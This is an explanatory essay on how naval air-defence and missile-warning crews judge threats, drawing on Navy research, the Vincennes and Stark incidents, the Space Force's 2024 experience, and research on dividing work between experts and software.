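The last table used invented accuracy figures because nobody seems to have published measurements of how well missile-warning crews perform in a raid. The closest research concerns US Navy air-defence officers, who sit in a warship's Combat Information Center and judge whether approaching aircraft are hostile. The Navy began funding much of this research after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate USS Stark failed to recognise that an Iraqi jet was attacking, and the jet's missiles killed 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

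### The cues officers use

*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises a series of studies of Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships. The researchers recorded which cues the participants used to assess each aircraft, and in what order. They gave the most weight to cues that participants used often and early.

The list had 18 cues, but participants typically used only 6 to 13. The six most important were where the aircraft came from, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to a commercial air route, and its radar emissions. Course, speed and distance, which the simplest scoring rules depend on, were not among the six.

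Participants seemed to decide early what kind of aircraft they were looking at, then check the cues against what they expected of that kind. Liebhaber and Feher call these expectations a template. The better an aircraft fitted its template, the lower its threat rating. Unexpected data raised the rating by different amounts. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots added 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7, while 500 knots added 1.8.

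This method is quick, but the researchers saw no evidence that anyone switched to a different template when the data conflicted with the first one. Participants fitted the conflicting data into the template they already had, and in about 36 percent of these cases they offered an explanation, such as a plausible reason for the aircraft's behaviour. A single unexpected reading among the top six cues could also change the rating, even if the overall pattern had changed little.

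Liebhaber and Feher then described a rule-based program that imitates this process. Its ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants, accounting for about half of the variation in the participants' ratings. Judging by the published significance level, this comparison covered only about ten tracks. It also measured whether the program agreed with the officers, not whether either was right. Such a program could spare a crew some routine scoring, but it would copy any mistakes the officers shared.

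Air-defence officers told the researchers that they preferred the labels high, medium and low to numerical threat ratings, which they distrusted because numbers look more precise than the data allow. Their objection is reasonable for an uncalibrated score, but three labels can hide important differences. In the earlier example of 200 tracks, raising the alarm threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 doubled the number of missed warheads, yet an officer might call both values "high". A screen could show both the label and the number.

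### Recognising a familiar pattern

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein found a similar reliance on familiar patterns among fire commanders. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which he wrote with Daniel Kahneman, describes the research. The commanders usually thought of only one plan, although Klein's team had expected them to compare two. They imagined carrying the plan out, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and considered another only if they could not repair the first. This worked because they could draw on more than ten years of real and imagined fires, so their first idea was usually good.

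Air-defence crews seem to work in much the same way. In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) set out to identify the decisions that anti-air warfare officers make and the strategies and cues they use. When researchers analysed how command teams worked out what was happening, they classed 87 percent of the information exchanges as matching events to earlier experience and 12 percent as building a new explanation.

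A missile-warning operator who has watched hundreds of launches may recognise a missile type quickly. A neural network can learn the same patterns if it has enough recordings, and it does not get tired, but experienced people are harder to replace when the pattern is new.

### Building a story when nothing fits

Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and colleagues studied these less familiar cases. *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Wolf, 1996) sets out their theory that skilled people first recognise a situation and then check whether they have recognised it correctly. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) analyses nine real incidents in which naval officers had to decide whether to fire at an unidentified contact, using accounts that Klein, Kaempf and their colleagues had collected in interviews and published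 in 1996.

In one incident, an aircraft suddenly appeared on radar close to a US ship in the Gulf of Sidra, off Libya. It flew towards the ship, did not answer the radio, and then began to circle. The tactical action officer, who runs the ship's fighting from the Combat Information Center, suspected a Libyan attack, but he could explain the circling only by assuming that the attacker's radar had broken. The captain considered whether a friendly pilot with a broken radio was making a poor attempt at the triangular flight path that identified returning aircraft. Both explanations required an equipment failure, but an attacker with a broken radar would hardly circle in plain view. The captain thought, correctly, that the aircraft was friendly, but he kept his weapons ready in case he was wrong.

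In another incident, an officer considered four explanations for a slow, low aircraft approaching from the direction of Iran. The pilot might have been searching for the ship by eye, but he was flying in a straight line. He might already have known where the ship was, but he was not heading directly for it. He was not using radar to find a target. The remaining explanation was that he intended to fire blind, which the officer thought unlikely. The officer delayed firing and aimed his fire-control radar at the aircraft as a warning. The pilot immediately switched on his IFF, which showed that he was friendly.

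Each story gave the officer something specific to check. A tool could compute a probability of hostile intent from the same cues, but an aircraft scored at 70 percent hostile is still either hostile or not. Cohen and colleagues argue that officers cannot picture or plan for an average of the two. Their argument has merit because the crew needs to know what evidence to look for next. But the crew also needs a probability to decide when the risk is high enough to act, and a convincing story does not provide one.

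According to Cohen and colleagues, less experienced officers often considered only a contact's speed, altitude, distance and heading, and tended to be ready to shoot as soon as it came within the official range of its weapons. More experienced officers used the available time to ask at what range this enemy had actually fired in the past, how good the visibility was, and what the aircraft would have to do before launching. They also asked whether the aircraft could have detected the ship at that distance and why it would attack this ship instead of a better target nearby.

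Cohen and colleagues then tried to teach these habits. In their main exercise, an instructor tells the officers that an infallible crystal ball has shown their conclusion to be wrong, and the officers have to explain how the evidence could still be true. The first experiment compared 40 officers who had 90 minutes of training with 20 who took a different class. The second tested 35 officers before and after two training sessions, with no comparison group. The table shows averages for each pause in a simulated scenario.

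| | First experiment: untrained and trained | Second experiment: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of conflicting evidence found | 0.9 and 1.4 | 1.6 and 2.6 |
| Possible explanations of a contact's intent | 3.3 and 3.6 | 2.7 and 3.8 |
| Agreement with an expert, in one scenario | 43% and 77% | 60% and 81% |
| Agreement with an expert, in the other scenario | No change | No change |

The small difference in explanations in the first experiment could easily be due to chance. The training clearly helped officers notice conflicting evidence, but accuracy improved in only two of the four tests, and in the second experiment the improvement was statistically clear at only one of the three pauses. The expert was the retired officer who had designed the scenarios. The researchers stopped the action while participants wrote their answers, so the results do not show how well anyone would perform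 in a raid.

Cohen and colleagues taught officers to think this carefully about a contact only if they had time, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation was unusual. With 3.6 seconds per missile, a warning crew doesn't have time to do this for most tracks, but it might for one or two, such as a slow track that could be a friendly aircraft. Planners can also do much of this thinking before a raid by working out what an attack on each base would look like.

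### When a crew believes the wrong story

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military jets also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated the shootdown for the Navy, found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian IFF code. Crew members nevertheless reported that it was descending towards the ship. An operator had also reported a military code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport. The ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

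Fogarty's investigation concluded that crew members who already believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit that belief. Liebhaber and Feher later found a milder form of the same tendency in participants who kept their first template. Experience does not remove this danger, and it can make a wrong interpretation easier to maintain, because an experienced officer can think of more ways to explain a fact that doesn't fit.

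The crystal-ball exercise is meant to break this habit, but it takes a few minutes in a classroom. The Vincennes crew had only a few minutes in total, during a gun battle.

A better display might have helped more. The crew saw the airliner's altitude as a number on a small screen and had to compare readings to tell whether it was climbing. A graph of its altitude over the last minute would have made this obvious. The system had also changed the airliner's track number during the encounter, and some later analysts suspect that someone looked up the old number and read out the altitude of a different aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher's proposed display lists each aircraft's earlier track numbers, as officers had requested.

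Neither improvement needs machine learning. Simple software could also compare the crew's reports with the sensor data and warn when an aircraft reported as descending is climbing. A threat-ranking tool would also have had the correct altitude, but if the operator had entered the mistaken military code, the tool would have been misled just as a person could be, and would have ranked the airliner as a greater threat.

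The Stark's crew made the opposite mistake. Iraqi jets often flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and Iraq was not at war with the United States, so a single Iraqi jet looked routine. The crew had seen many harmless flights and no attacks on American ships. Software trained on the same flights would probably also have given the jet a low threat score.

### What changed between April and October 2024

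The best public example of warning crews improving with practice comes from the months between Iran's two attacks on Israel in 2024. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, based on interviews, that the Space Force's debriefs after the April attack convinced Colonel Schmitt of Mission Delta 4 to expect more attacks of that size. The 2nd Space Warning Squadron used data from the April attack to build new training scenarios, and its planners wrote new procedures for handling many missiles at once. The 11th Space Warning Squadron learned some of these techniques before its crew worked the October attack.

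The Space Force was also introducing a new rotation system that set aside time for training away from daily operations. In training, crews received simulated intelligence, planned their response and then worked through the raid. Schmitt and his senior enlisted leader said they had also found ways to increase coverage without adding people, but would not explain how.

At the operations centre in California, staff limited their reporting script to the critical information and the people who needed it. They also removed some of the choke points in the data flow, so people and computers could record far more events. Space Systems Command sped up software updates that presented the data more clearly.

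In a separate change, the Missile Defense Agency cut the time needed to get software updates to sailors under fire to less than a week, according to its director, Lieutenant General Collins, in the panel discussion reported by Davis. This helped the ships that were shooting down missiles, but it should not be counted as an improvement in warning.

The major in California said that data quality and warning times were far better in October. Lieutenant General Schiess said that the crews were "much faster" and had worked through some of the delays. Captain Lane led the crew section for the infrared satellites during the October attack. Ayre writes in his profile of her that her team tracked nearly 200 missiles and cut processing times by more than 38 percent. He also credits the team with a 74 percent reduction across 150 missile-defence engagements, but does not say what was reduced.

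If the whole process took 38 percent less time, the same crew could handle about 1.6 times as many missiles (1 / 0.62). But Ayre does not give the times before and after, or say which part of the work they cover. The Space Force published the 38 percent figure in an article praising one of its own officers, and no outside body seems to have checked it.

The two attacks also differed. Unlike April's mixed raid, the October attack consisted almost entirely of ballistic missiles, launched from several places. That may have made October easier in some ways, because the crews had fewer kinds of weapon to sort, although more ballistic missiles arrived. A lieutenant who commanded the 11th Squadron's crew recalled a lot of waiting beforehand, which suggests the crew expected an attack.

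Several changes happened at once, so nobody can tell from these accounts how much each one helped. To find out, the Space Force could replay its recording of the April attack to crews who have not already trained on it. It could randomly assign each crew the old or new script and the old or new software, then compare the four combinations.

The officers credited the improvement to training, procedures and ordinary software, and none of them credited AI. A company selling a new tool would therefore take credit for improvements the crews had already made without it if it compared the tool with the crews of April 2024. The fair comparison is with a well-trained crew using the October procedures.

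### When an expert's judgement deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree, but agreed that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must contain regular patterns that people can use as cues, and people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. An experienced nurse on a ward for newborn babies can develop reliable intuition about infection because she sees many sick infants, infection has early signs, and test results soon show whether she was right. Experts who make long-range political forecasts meet neither condition, and in a 15-year study they did no better than newspaper readers.

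Missile warning meets the first condition fairly well. Physics limits how a missile can fly, and motors of the same type burn in similar ways. Kahneman and Klein give warfare as an example of an activity that is uncertain but has patterns people can learn. But the enemy can change those patterns, as Russia did with its missiles in 2025.

The second condition is harder to meet because few crews see many large raids. Suppose six take place during an operator's two-year posting and five crews share the shifts equally. The operator will be on duty for an average of 1.2 raids, and has a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶) of missing all six. Single launches and false alarms are much more common, so an operator can become very good at recognising one missile without learning to handle a hundred at once.

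Feedback also depends on the task. An operator who predicts an impact point may learn within minutes whether it was right. But when an interceptor destroys a decoy that the crew called a warhead, the crew will probably remember it as a success and become more confident about the next similar decoy. Kahneman and Klein describe a worse example, an early 20th-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would get typhoid but was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands.

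Simulators can provide both raids and feedback, so the training between April and October made sense. But crews, like neural networks, can learn a simulation's mistakes.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an operator has learned the right lessons. Kahneman and Klein found that people cannot reliably tell a skilled intuition from a lucky guess, and that professionals often feel just as sure about tasks in which they have no skill. They mention auditors who are expert at checking accounts but less skilled at noticing fraud. Similarly, an operator who can identify a missile at a glance may be no better than a beginner at judging whether a second wave is coming. The lieutenant who commanded the October crew said he couldn't think of anything that had gone poorly. He may be right, but the recorded data would be better evidence of how the crew performed.

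### Dividing the work task by task

Research on other professions roughly indicates which tasks software should take over. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared expert judgement with statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no real difference. Formulas were especially useful when the cues were weak, because they applied the cues the same way every time. They also did well in very predictable conditions, where people err mainly through occasional lapses of attention.

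But a formula needs the right inputs, a reliable measure of success, many similar cases to learn from, and conditions stable enough that it doesn't become out of date. The table applies these requirements to a crew's tasks in a raid. It is a judgement based on the evidence so far, since nobody has published a trial that tests all of these tasks.

| Task | What a tool does better | What still needs a person | Evidence |
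|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Keeps a running count of every track | Investigating a mismatch with the number of launches | Strong for the methods, but no public error rates from raids |
| Correlating detections | Compares thousands of possible matchings a second | Very little during the raid | Strong, because people cannot do the calculations in time |
| Typing missiles | Compares each launch with all known types | Deciding what to do about a possible new type | Fair for known types, weak for new ones |
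| Ranking threats | Recalculates expected loss with every update | Resolving near ties and adding information the tool lacks | Good in theory, with few tests under raid conditions |
| Spotting a faulty sensor | Checks constantly for known faults | Recognising a fault that nobody had foreseen | Mixed, mostly from single accidents |
| Reading intent | Gathers the cues and shows which ones conflict | Judging what an aircraft or drone is trying to do | Small studies of naval officers |
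| Setting values | Shows how a change in value affects the ranking | Deciding what to protect first | A choice that data cannot settle |
| Answering for the decision | Records what the crew saw and did | Accepting responsibility and explaining the decision | A matter of law and policy |

Correlation is the task that most clearly calls for software. When objects fly close together, there are far too many possible matches for even the most experienced person to check. Crews already leave this work to software, so a better model would mostly replace an older program and would change the number of people needed very little.

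Ranking is also suited to software, partly because people are inconsistent. In an experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. A researcher wrote a simple formula to imitate each clinician, and the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians on new cases. The clinicians knew which results mattered but did not weigh them consistently. A program that copied an experienced warning officer might therefore rank routine tracks better than the officer does. It could not use information from an allied radar site's call unless somebody entered it into the system.

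The evidence on faulty sensors does not clearly favour crews or software. Neither detected Patriot's clock error at Dhahran, which was found only in recorded data. Once people know about a fault like that, a simple rule can check for it every second. Software can also detect when one radar's readings conflict with those of three others, but a person has to find out whether that radar is broken or is the only one working correctly. During a raid, phoning the radar site may be the quickest way to find out.

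A person can add little when judging the intent behind a ballistic missile, but an experienced officer can ask why a slow aircraft would approach so openly or whether it could have detected the ship, as the officers in Cohen's incidents did. People can also get this badly wrong, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Future software may learn to make these judgements, but at present there are few recorded cases to train it on.

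Software cannot replace a person in the last two tasks, however accurate it becomes. A commander has to decide how important it is to protect a hospital compared with a runway, and someone has to answer to an inquiry if that decision was wrong.

### Keeping skills when the tool does the routine work

Giving routine work to a tool takes practice away from the people who must step in when it fails. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described this problem. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator also has to monitor the machine, although people are bad at watching for rare faults over long periods. Bainbridge argued that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely get to practise.

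A warning crew could lose much of its practice if a tool takes over most assessments. Suppose an operator assesses 200 possible launches a month, and a new tool takes over 95 percent of them. The operator is left with 10 a month, and needs 20 months to assess as many as before in one. The remaining cases will probably be harder and more instructive, so the loss of practice may be less than 95 percent. But an operator who no longer sees ordinary launches may find it harder to recognise an unusual one.

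John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns of 2003, argued that the Army had trained them to follow drills and trust the system without giving them enough expertise to judge when it was wrong. He also thought automation had encouraged the Army to believe that less experienced people could operate Patriot. In his view, supervising an automated system takes more skill than following its instructions.

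Military personnel also change jobs every few years, so a unit can lose its experience even without a new tool. The crew on duty in April 2024 had only just formed. People who worked through both of that year's attacks can teach others, as Captain Lane did by becoming an instructor after her deployment, but most will eventually move on. Schiess has warned that crews also need to prepare for attacks that last much longer than a day, which would leave experienced people less time to rest or teach.

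Doing some routine work without the tool can help crews preserve their skill. A squadron could have operators assess one launch in ten before they see the software's answer. In the earlier example, that would add 19 cases a month to the operator's 10. It would also produce a steady record of how often the crew and the tool are right, which evaluators could use to decide how to divide work between them. The tool could still process those launches in the background and raise an alarm if the operator missed one.

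Software might also help to preserve knowledge. *DAF-MIT AI Accelerator Phantom projects show human expertise remains central* (Leonard, 2026) describes five projects by military fellows at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in a programme run with the US Department of the Air Force. One searches engineering records to help investigate satellite faults after the experts on those satellites have left. Another searches decades of flight-test records for known hazards. Two others draft test documents and cyber reports for people to review, and the fifth helps commanders track staffing.

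These projects are weak evidence for Leonard's conclusion that expertise remains central to military AI, though the conclusion may well be true. The fellows were halfway through their work when they presented it in March 2026, and the article mostly reports what they expected their tools to achieve. None of the projects dealt with missile warning, where an operator has only seconds to check the software's output during a raid. An engineer investigating a satellite fault can spend hours checking a source that the software has found.

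The staffing project, ORBIT, is the most relevant to warning crews. It scores a unit's readiness by how many people are available, what they are qualified to do and how much experience they have, instead of by headcount alone. Commanders of a missile-warning squadron would also need to know how many people on each shift have worked through a large raid, and how many have recently practised doing so with the new tool switched off.
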